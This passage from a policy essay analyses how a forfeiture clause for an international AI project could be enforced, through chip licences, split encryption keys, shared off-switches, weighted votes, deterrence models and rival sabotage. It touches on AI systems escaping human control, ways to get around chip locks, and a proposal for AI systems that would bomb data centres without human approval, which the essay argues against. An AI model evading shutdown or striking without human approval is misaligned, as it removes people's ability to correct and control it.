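Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules, so that no single approver can blackmail the others by threatening not to sign. The threat would be worst from an approver that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because its refusal could disable everyone else's computers while its own kept running.

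Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this, but it creates the danger in the last row. All three might agree on stricter rules, and then one could privately sign an extension of the old ones for some of its data centres. The chips could report which version they are running, but a government could claim that the chips failing to report were lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a sealed device that cannot issue two conflicting signatures. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that to later research.

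These rules involve the same choices as those at the Security Council. If an offender's chips need every approver's signature, one government can impose the penalty by refusing to sign, as under the Iran clause, but if they need only one signature, a single ally can keep the chips running by signing, much as it could block a penalty with an ordinary veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a single signature for licences that apply to individual devices because this protects owners against abuse, though it also protects offenders that have a powerful ally.

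Some people would not see refusing to sign as blackmail. Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' computing power. A country falling behind could use this to make the leader slow down or share its technology. That might keep the weaker country from doing something more desperate, but the leader would have to agree to the arrangement while still ahead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES (2020), raises the more ordinary problem that members with shared control might shut the system down so often that it is no longer worth sharing.

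A refusal does less damage if the chip can still be used in a limited way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that level, a site with 10,000 chips would need about ten months for a run of 10²⁴ operations, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish in a month, so a fixed percentage is too generous to the largest owners.

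Aarne and Petrie would instead allow any computation on small clusters with slow connections to other chips, and perhaps the continued use of models already approved as safe. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. An owner whose chips can still run its existing models also has less to lose from forfeiture.

### A key that no member holds alone

A joint project would own model weights as well as computing power, and the weights might be its most valuable asset. The members can encrypt the weights and split the key so that any *k* of the *n* members can decrypt them but fewer than *k* cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key this way in 1979.

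Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone picks another number at random, say 5, and adds it to the key once for the first member, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 12, 17 and 22. The first two members see that their shares differ by 5, so they subtract 5 from 12 and get 7. The first member alone has 12, which could be 7 plus 5, or 4 plus 8. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

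The person who picks the numbers in this example knows the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a way to avoid that for organisations that analyse data together. Each site in turn adds its own secret part to a joint key, so the complete secret never exists in one place. Decryption requires a contribution from every site, so any one of them can block it.

For a project with five members, the choice of *k* has these effects:

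| Shares needed | Smallest group that can unlock the model | Smallest group that can stop everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A forfeiture clause works only if the offenders cannot unlock the model by themselves and the other members can unlock it without them. If up to two of the five members might cheat together, only a threshold of three shares (*k* = 3) meets both conditions. With four members, no threshold does, because two cheats would hold as many shares as the two honest members. Requiring all five shares would be the worst choice for forfeiture, since an expelled member could lock everyone else out by withholding its share.

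The other members stop contributing their shares, so no one has to seize anything from the offender. But the offender's own share still counts towards the three, so it would need to persuade only two of the remaining members to help. The remaining members should therefore re-encrypt their copy under a new key, although the offender could keep its old share and a copy of the old file.

Splitting the key protects a file in storage. To run the model in the ordinary way, three members must combine their shares on some computer, and whoever controls that computer could then copy the unlocked weights. In a joint project, that would probably be the host state.

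*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists several ways around this under the name *shared model governance*, meaning that nobody can train or run a model unless all parties agree. The members can compute on encrypted or split numbers without putting the weights together. They can also use a sealed area of a chip that proves which program it is running before anyone sends it secrets.

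*CryptGPU* (2021) describes a system of the first sort, in which three computers train or run a model on values split among them. It assumes that all three follow the procedure and that no two of them combine their data, which are strong assumptions to make about governments in a dispute.

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tried a method that needs less computation, giving each party a different part of the model. They measured how much training it would take to replace a missing part. Replacing it was harder for models trained by trial and error in video games than for models that classify images. The type and position of the missing part mattered more than its size, so a member with a fifth of the weights might be nearly indispensable or easily replaceable. A member could also become replaceable as training gets cheaper.

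### Switches that several governments share

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) called for a "symmetric international off-switch" that would let countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China quickly deactivate AI systems around the world. It was meant for emergencies, such as an AI system escaping human control. Unlike systems that need a signed licence to keep running, these would run by default until someone pressed the switch.

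A switch that turns off everyone's systems is a poor way to punish one offender. The innocent members would lose as much as the guilty one, so the threat would be hard to believe. Forfeiture needs a switch that affects only the offender's machines, but a few members could misuse such a switch against a competitor.

Access to an AI system can also be cut off without a switch in the chip. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that someone could cut a data centre's power, block its network connections or withdraw a user's access to a model. Different companies and officials control each of these, and they may have no connection with the system's developer. A shutdown order therefore works only if it reaches the right people and they obey it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider cutting a site's power the most dependable last resort, provided that all the chips are in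 monitored facilities. But if the host's own engineers control the power supply, the host can still refuse to cut it.

A switch could also slow the chips down instead of stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same machines. It proposes continuous control that the AI model cannot reach. A forfeiture clause could then impose partial penalties, such as taking away a tenth of the offender's computing power for each unexplained week in its records.

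The three technologies affect the five points of discretion differently.

| Point of discretion | Lapsing licence | Split key | Shared off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the breach | Stays with people, except for limits that a chip can count | Stays with people | Stays with people |
| Invoking the clause | Moves to whoever may withhold a signature | Moves to the members with the other shares | Moves to whoever may order a shutdown |
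| Stopping it | The owner cannot; enough approvers can, by signing | The owner cannot; enough members can, by lending their shares | Those who gave the order can cancel it; an operator can ignore it |
| Carrying it out | Removed, because the chip stops by itself | Removed for a file that is still locked | Moves to whoever controls the power, network or chips |
| Restoring the stake | Needs new signatures | Needs the other members' cooperation | Moves to whoever can turn the system back on |

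Under licences and split keys, an owner forfeits its stake if nobody acts, so an innocent owner has to persuade others to restore it. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the approvers to sign unless an independent panel has found a breach. The locks cannot enforce this duty, so an approver that ignores it would have to face some other penalty.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Governments can already buy some components of a system that would enforce a treaty, but not the whole system. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware methods in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

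| Technology | Status |
|---|---|
| Splitting an encryption key | In ordinary use |
| Chips that accept only signed firmware and can prove what they are running | On sale, for example in Nvidia's H100 |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its signals | Possible soon with existing chips, according to Ansari |
| A chip that stops or slows down without a licence | Plausible, but without a working prototype in Ansari's review |
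| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters and locks, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses the security features of existing chips. It would be faster to introduce but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat.

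Another open practical question is what a joint training run should do if one government fails to answer a request for its signature. If silence counted as refusal, a cyberattack on one ministry could stop the project, but if it counted as consent, a government could not object whenever its connection failed.

Treaty proposals include chip controls that are not yet fully developed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four include kill switches and three include licences that chips check offline. One of those three is the "pause button" that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to build, described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They acknowledge that some of its parts are not ready to use, especially those that need changes to the chips.

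In the United States, most recent legislative work has been about locating chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent chip smuggling to China. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and by November Congress was negotiating over it as part of the annual defence bill. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of a mechanism inside the chip.

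The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia, which is a member of the association, did not comment on Foster's account. It already offers customers optional software that reports where their chips are, although Parameter, a news site, says the software cannot disable the chips.

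An engineer told Reuters that a location check would identify only the country a chip is in. That would be enough to detect a chip in the wrong country, but a forfeiture clause would also need a way to lock the chip. Foreign buyers may not accept such a lock. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the concern that tracking alone could drive them away from American chips. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not let another government hold that power over them.

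By November 2026, California's governor and members of both houses of the US Congress had also proposed measures to develop or require kill switches, and some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown. A national switch would make the problem of the host state worse for foreign partners, because the host's government could lawfully shut down a joint project on its own.

### Inspections or fixed rules

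Even if the locks worked, Aarne and Petrie doubt states should rely on them entirely. They compare an agreement in which chips enforce the rules with one in which chips only provide proof of how they were used, and governments retaliate against cheaters by other means. They think the second would probably be more stable, and use a simple model of two rival powers to explain why.

In the model, the status quo, in which both powers keep the agreement, is worth 1. If one of them breaks it, both start to race. Winning the race is worth *V*, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of a catastrophe during the race is *c*. If there is no catastrophe, the first to cheat wins with probability *w*. Cheating is therefore worth *V* × (1 − *c*) × *w*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

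Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times the status quo and that a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Value of winning (*V*) | Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
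| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 100%, so it never pays |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

In general, cheating is never worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 − 1/*V*, where *V* is the value a government places on dominance relative to the status quo. The more it values dominance, the higher this threshold. A government that values dominance at twice the status quo would cheat with only slightly better than even odds of winning, unless it thought the race was very dangerous.

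The case for inspections depends on *w*, the cheat's chance of winning. If chips only report violations, the other power can restart its own programme as soon as it learns of one, so the cheat gains little. Suppose *w* is 55%. With *V* at 1.5 and *c* at 10%, cheating is worth 0.74, and the agreement holds. Now suppose that chips enforce the rules and one power has secretly found a way around them. When its rival discovers this, the rival's own chips are still locked, so *w* might be 85%. Cheating is then worth 1.15 and the agreement fails, because locks that work well on everyone else increase what a country gains by being the only one to defeat them.

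One argument for locks is that an agreement based on inspections leaves every power with large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, every power could turn to prohibited work at once. Aarne and Petrie also accept that locks would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could give a country a decisive advantage, because retaliation would come too late. In April 2025 they did not think such a quick advantage was plausible. A very large site could complete a prohibited run within hours, but turning the resulting model into military power would take longer.

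Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model also makes cheating look worse than it probably is, because few governments would consider losing to a rival as bad as a catastrophe that ruins both. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main case would fall from 74% to about 68%.

In the same calculation, if forfeiting its licences would lower a cheat's chance of winning from 80% to 70%, the value of cheating drops from 1.08 to 0.95. The penalty works only if the cheat has not already bypassed the locks. It would also help to let the other approvers quickly unlock their own chips once a panel has confirmed a breach, so that the honest members are not the only ones still bound by the rules.

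Licences would be particularly useful when chips go missing. Suppose a government reports that 5,000 chips disappeared during shipping, and its partners suspect the chips are in a secret data centre. The partners could refuse licences for those chips alone. This would soon make the chips useless if the government were hiding them, without harming a government that had really lost them. Few other penalties do so little harm to an honest owner, so the partners could impose this one on weak evidence.

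### AI agents that refuse an order

People still have to run the data centre, pay out deposits and update the register of votes, and a government could order them to ignore a forfeiture. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests another approach. States would deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which would follow their government's instructions except where these would violate a designated treaty. The article describes this as a self-executing commitment.

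Such an agent could carry out a forfeiture clause, for example by managing access to a joint project's computers. It would refuse if the host ordered it to keep serving an expelled member or to cut off a member that had done nothing wrong. The host would then have less discretion to block the penalty or impose it.

But the agent would also have to interpret the treaty, and lawyers disagree even about texts as short as paragraph 11 of the Iran resolution. The article discusses two approaches. Agents could apply the general rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up their own tribunal. For forfeiture, it would be safer to give the agent very little to interpret, for example by having it act only on a signed ruling from an independent panel, much as the Dutch bank did with Iran's Security Account.

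The host could also replace the agent with a more obedient one, so its partners would need continuing proof that the right agent was in control. That proof might have to come from the chips, so treaty-following agents would depend on much of the same hardware as a licence system. They would also add the risk that the agent misunderstands its instructions or can be tricked. The article presents the idea as conditional on solving several technical, legal and political problems.

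### What a member can keep

All these methods affect only future use. Once a member has an unlocked copy of the weights, its partners cannot disable that copy by withholding a key share. They also cannot recall it or be sure that the member has returned every copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a developer releases a model publicly and it spreads so widely that no off-switch could work.

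A copy also reduces the size of the stake. Suppose access to the project's models and computers is worth 100 to a member, but a copy of the current model would preserve 60 of that after expulsion. The member would lose only 40, less than the minimum of 61 in the worked example. The copy would lose value as the project trained better models, so a member that expected progress to continue would have more to lose from expulsion.

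Engineers who worked on the project would also remember how they built the model. A member that left could use that knowledge to train a similar one, and would probably make fewer mistakes the second time. The partners could restrict which staff see which parts of the work, but this would slow the project and give members less reason to join.

Tamper protection may fail as well. Aarne and Petrie note that bypassing limits on large training runs would mean compromising many chips, while stealing a model might require compromising only one. Ansari therefore recommends inspections and hardware that reveals tampering, rather than trying to build hardware that nobody can break into. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips without such protection will stay in use for years. A member with enough of these chips, or with an undeclared data centre, could run a stolen model without anyone's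 permission.

The partners could keep the model's weights under joint control, rather than give each member a copy, and let members use the model through licensed computers. Expelling a member would then end its access to the current model as well as to later ones. However, members could not use the model independently in an emergency, and some governments may consider that ability the main reason for joining.

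## A forfeiture clause for a joint AI project, tested on four cases

The most concrete published plan for a joint AI project is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It includes a draft treaty. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The author expects many of the details to be wrong and, in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, reports having become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

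The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. No member could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's approval. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The shares would be divided as follows.

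| Shareholder | Share | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Anyone else who buys in | 23% | Countries do, companies and individuals do not |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has neither trained a model above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. The draft treaty makes enforcement a "major decision", which requires two-thirds of the votes, but it does not specify what a member would lose for breaking the rules. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves enforcement to future work.

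### Who can block a penalty

Any member with more than a third of the votes can block its own punishment. Only the United States would have that many votes, and it could also block the punishment of any other member. If all shares were voted, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely more than the two-thirds they need. If one of the smaller founders were the accused and voted no, the other eight would be about 1.5 percentage points short of two-thirds.

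The American share of the votes could also be much larger than 52%, because shares bought by companies do not vote.

| Which shares vote | Voting shares | American part of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52% |
| All except the 23%, because companies buy it | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% |

In the last two rows, the United States has a two-thirds majority and could decide alone whether to punish anyone. American companies could bring this about just by buying the shares on offer. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

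### Reversing the vote

Suppose instead that the treaty made a member forfeit its stake after a breach unless members holding two-thirds of the votes waived the penalty. The next table applies this rule to the United States, assuming the eight other founders hold about 1.9% each.

| Voting shares | If the United States votes, it needs | If it does not vote, a waiver needs | Smaller founders that could then block a waiver by themselves |
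|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.7 more votes | 32 of 48 | None, even if all eight refuse |
| 77 | No help | 16.7 of 25 | Any five |
| 67 | No help | 10 of 15 | Any three |

If the accused can vote, reversing the default does little to restrain the United States. It could excuse itself in two of the three situations, and in the other it would need fewer than a third of the remaining votes.

Excluding the accused country from the vote helps, but it isn't enough. When all shares vote, the countries outside the founding group have 33 votes, one more than a waiver requires, so they could excuse the United States even if all eight other founders objected.

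Losing its own vote changes almost nothing for a small founder, because the outcome depends on the United States. When countries own all the shares for sale, no waiver can pass without US support. When companies own them, the United States has 52 of the remaining 75 votes and can grant a waiver alone.

The founders' condition fixes most of this. If a waiver also needed six of the eight founders that were not accused, any three of them could keep a penalty in place, whoever owned the other shares. The United States could still insist on punishing a small member, since it would always have more than a third of the votes. Somebody else therefore has to decide whether there was a breach. A full clause might work like this:

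1. When inspectors report a serious anomaly, the suspicious computers stop, and an independent panel opens a case without waiting for a government to complain.
2. The panel rules within two days on a public event, such as the expulsion of inspectors, and within thirty days on disputed evidence.
3. If the panel confirms a breach, the member loses its votes and its access to new models. It has thirty days to put right anything that it can.
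4. It then forfeits its deposit and shares, unless two-thirds of the votes and six of the eight other founders waive the penalty. The accused does not vote.
5. Its rights return by default once the panel certifies that it has met conditions published in advance.

Panel members should stay in office until someone replaces them, so that no government can disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

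The United States might refuse to sign this. Forethought's proposal gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leaves daily control to the United States, partly because Forethought doubts that the United States would accept less. A forfeiture clause could be one of those few decisions. In return, the United States would get money, researchers and chip-making equipment from its partners, who could threaten to withhold all three if it refused.

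### Keys that ignore shareholdings

Forethought would also encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that any six could unlock the model and any four could keep it locked by refusing. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought includes for their role in making chips, could do this without the English-speaking members.

Each founder holds one part of the key, however many shares it owns. An expelled United States would need help from five other founders to unlock the model weights, while the other eight could unlock them without it even if two refused. As long as the weights stay encrypted, the key is a better check on the largest member than any vote weighted by shares.

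### What a member could lose

The table ranks the possible stakes, starting with those that depend least on the owner or the host state.

| Stake | Who has to act | How the owner or host could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Project officials, by not counting them | Ignore the project's decisions |
| Encrypted model weights | The other founders, by withholding their parts of the key | Copy the weights while a computer on its soil is running them |
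| Profits | Whoever collects the revenue | Keep what companies on its soil collect, unless customers pay a neutral bank |
| New advanced chips | Governments of chip-making countries, by refusing exports | Use the chips it already has |
| Use of the project's models | The data centre's operator, by cutting off access | Order an operator on its soil to keep the service running |

Votes are among the safest stakes, but few governments would give up a major military advantage to keep them. Chips and access to models matter more, especially to a small country that cannot make its own, but taking them away requires more governments and companies to cooperate.

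Shares alone would also be too small a stake for most founders. If the project were worth $1 trillion, a 1.9% share would be worth about $19 billion. In the earlier example, deterring a breach worth $30 billion required a stake of $61 billion. The remaining $42 billion would have to come from a deposit, chips or access to models.

### A small member trains in secret

Suppose one of the smaller founders secretly trains a model above the limit. The hardest part is detecting it. But a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months, and a site that large is difficult to hide. The project would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved.

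If inspectors notice something, their report goes straight to the panel, so no ally has to make the accusation. The United States might want to protect a country that hosts its military bases, but it would need five other founders to agree to a waiver.

The other members could carry out most of the penalty without the offender's help. Officials would stop counting its votes, exporters would stop sending it chips, and operators abroad would cut off its access. If the eight smaller founders shared their half of the computers equally, the offender would host about 6% of the project's computing power, and the licences for those chips could lapse. Restoring the offender's rights is harder, because nobody can be sure that it has deleted the model. The panel could restore those rights in stages, under closer inspection.

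The project may also be able to tolerate an occasional failure here. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. A secret project using the remaining 1% would fall behind the open ones. Kokotajlo argues that if 1% were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could get there in months. This argument is reassuring for a few years but not for decades, and only if the open projects keep advancing.

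### The largest member takes over the data centres on its soil

Forethought designed the split key and shared kill switches mainly in case the United States takes control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. Everyone would know it had done so, but the US government would probably call it a temporary security measure. The treaty should therefore list the acts that count as a breach, such as removing the operator or disabling a switch, so that the panel doesn't have to judge the motive.

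The panel could start the process within two days. The United States would have thirty days to stop it by persuading six of the eight other founders, most of which depend on it for their defence. Forfeiture would go ahead only if at least three of the eight resisted American pressure.

Even if they did, the penalty would be hard to carry out. In computing power alone, the United States would lose slightly by seizing the data centres at home, because it would trade its 52% share of the whole project for full control of the 50% on its soil. But if the weights were unlocked on an American computer at the time, it would also have the model. Sole control of an AGI and half of the computers could easily be worth more than 52% of a shared company.

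Forethought admits that the United States might not accept switches that other governments could use on all the data centres. It mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, the United States would have 78% and the others 22%. If the others kept their chips at home, they could not destroy any chips on US soil after a takeover. If they put them in American data centres, they could destroy 22% of the project's chips, out of the 50% located there. Each member's chips would therefore protect it best on a potential offender's territory.

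The United States would also have plenty of computing power outside the project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, compared with 79,000 for the rest of the G7. The paper proposes a partnership without the United States or China that would use as little computing power as possible in non-member countries. This would avoid an American takeover, but the partners would have to compete with far fewer chips.

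In practice, the United States and its partners would have to negotiate the restoration of the American stake. The United States would hold the data centres and the model, and its partners would have little to offer beyond chip-making equipment and the computers abroad.

### The trigger fires falsely

Suppose a faulty meter makes a Canadian data centre appear to use far more power than its declared work requires. The alarm automatically stops 10,000 chips and opens a case. A week's pause costs about $3.4 million at the price used earlier, whereas Canada's shares in a trillion-dollar project would be worth about $19 billion.

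The panel checks the meter and the data centre's records, which should settle most cases. In the earlier example, reviewers who cancelled 80% of false alarms cut an honest member's expected wrongful losses from $2.7 billion to about $0.6 billion.

If the panel makes a mistake, the members can still waive the penalty, but the United States can block a waiver. It would have a reason to if members divided forfeited shares in proportion to their own, because it would receive more than half of Canada's. A neutral bank should hold the shares until any appeal is over, and then perhaps pass them to the countries in good standing. If the alarm later proves false, the bank should return the shares automatically, and the project should pay for the lost computing time.

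A commercial deal from May 2026 shows the risk owners face without such protections. SpaceX had leased a data centre to Anthropic, and Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that the formal press release contained no such clause. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Under those terms, SpaceX would determine whether there had been a breach, invoke the clause, carry it out and decide whether to relent.

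Kill switches raise the same concern. Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to them, but doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the project would have about a 17% chance of a mistaken shutdown each year. Requiring four leaders would make a shutdown from independent mistakes very unlikely, and would match the number that can already lock the weights. But it would give the United States more time to disable the switches during a takeover.

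### A member sabotages the project

A member might corrupt the training data because it fears that the finished model will mostly serve the United States, or because it wants its own companies to catch up. This would be hard to prove, because bad data can look like an engineer's mistake and an outside government might have planted it. In the worked example, if a breach triggered the clause less than 20% of the time, no acceptable stake could deter it.

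The treaty could instead penalise something easier to observe, such as entering the training system without permission. The other members would have a strong motive to invoke the clause because all of them would be victims. The system's access records could trigger a referral automatically, so members would not have to expose their spies. The offending member's allies could still ask for a waiver, and they might have good grounds if it had acted to stop something dangerous.

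Carrying out the penalty raises a different problem here than in the other cases, because a member that wants the project to fail does not value its shares or votes and would not be deterred by losing them. The partners would need a stake that keeps its value whatever happens to the project, such as cash in a neutral bank, which could also pay for the damage. The clause could restore the member's votes after a fixed period but should not return money already spent on repairs.

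A member that thinks the project has become dangerous should also have a lawful way to stop it. Four founders could refuse to unlock the weights, and the treaty should protect them from forfeiture for doing so. Otherwise a worried government may decide that secretly sabotaging the project is safer than openly refusing.

### The case for leaving the decision to rivals

The main alternative to a forfeiture clause is for states to enforce restraint through sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage its project before it succeeds. Each rival decides for itself when the risk has become unacceptable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes measures that escalate from cyberattacks and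 corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

There is a good case for relying on the threat of sabotage rather than a forfeiture clause. The clause would bind only governments that sign it, but any rival able to reach the project could threaten to sabotage it. China would not be a founder of Forethought's project and might never join, but it could still deter an American takeover that frightened it. The threat also needs no panel, and no member can block it with a vote. A government that believes its survival is at stake will probably act on its own judgement whatever a treaty provides, so it may be wiser to plan for that than to rely on a panel.

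The strongest reason to prefer sabotage to forfeiture is that sabotage takes away what the offender hoped to gain, while forfeiture leaves it with its secret model. When that model is worth more to the offender than anything its partners can withhold, only an attack on the secret project removes the temptation to cheat.

But each side must be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out. New Zealand could vote to punish the United States but could not credibly threaten its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better surveillance and computer security may make covert sabotage and cyberattacks fail. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

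A joint project could write some of this power into its treaty. The members might put most advanced chips in a few remote sites, allow 30% of members to switch them off together, and accept that any state able to attack a site might do so as a last resort. In Forethought's project, who could use the switch would depend on how members counted the 30%. If they counted by shares, the United States could use it alone, but the eight other founders could not use it even together. If they counted by countries, any three founders could use it.

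### Punishing a rival at your own expense

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a form of deterrence that reduces the danger of war. The United States and China would slow AI development and agree that each could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, so neither would have to bomb the other's territory. Each country's chips would also need regular codes from the other to keep running.

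Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises three difficulties. The countries would have to detect a breach quickly, destroy the computers quickly, and be willing to do it. Speed matters because the deal would let them keep building chips. By the start of 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. An offender could also copy its weights and research elsewhere before it lost its data centres.

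Forethought worries most that a country might be unwilling to punish a breach. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first in nuclear deterrence would here discourage it from enforcing the agreement. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, along with much of its economy, which would rely on AI by then. It would also fall further behind the United States. Under the plan, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only about a tenth as much if both lost everything except the older chips they had put in storage.

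Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and considers that an advantage. If destroying a rival's computers involved little loss, governments would threaten it over tariffs. They should be willing to do it only to prevent something worse, and should handle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of abuse, but an offender could still bet that no government would go through with it.

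To remove that doubt, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres after a violation without human approval. This would make forfeiture fully automatic, even after a false alarm. Canada could get its shares back after a meter failed, but nobody could undo the destruction of its data centres or the war that might follow. Automatic penalties are safest when the parties can reverse them, so people should probably keep control of any decision to destroy data centres, even though that makes the threat less certain.

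Forfeiture therefore works better than deterrence when a small member trains in secret, when measurements are disputed, and when a member can correct its breach. It also gives weak states a say. Deterrence works better against countries outside the agreement, and against a host that has seized the machines if the host's rivals can reach the machines and would accept the consequences.

### When a member's own AI is worth more than its stake

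In the worked example, a stake of 100 deters any breach worth less than about 50. If a secret AI programme is worth 30 today and its value doubles every year, the stake will be too small to deter it after about nine months. A cash deposit would have to double every year too, and few parliaments would agree to that.

Access to the project's models and chips should become more valuable as the technology improves, which makes it a better stake than cash as long as the project stays ahead. But a member whose own AI has caught up no longer needs that access, so its stake is worth least when it has the most to gain from leaving. This is a particular danger with the United States, which has the most computers outside the project.

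Combining the two approaches would help for a time. In the worked example, no acceptable stake could deter a breach worth 150. If rivals had a 60% chance of wrecking the secret programme, the breach would be worth only 60 on average, and a stake of 121 would be enough to deter it. The calculation leaves out the risks of war and of an attack on an innocent member, either of which could make governments unwilling to join.

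Kokotajlo describes how such an arrangement might still fail. After several years, American companies announce that they can build superintelligence safely, and a new president lets them go ahead. Other governments are unconvinced, but they think things will probably turn out well, and they are unwilling to wreck the world economy over a smaller chance of disaster. A forfeiture clause would give them a penalty stronger than a protest but short of an attack. They could withhold the American share of the profits and the project's encrypted weights, and refuse to export chip-making equipment. A president who expected to have superintelligence within months would probably accept all of those losses.
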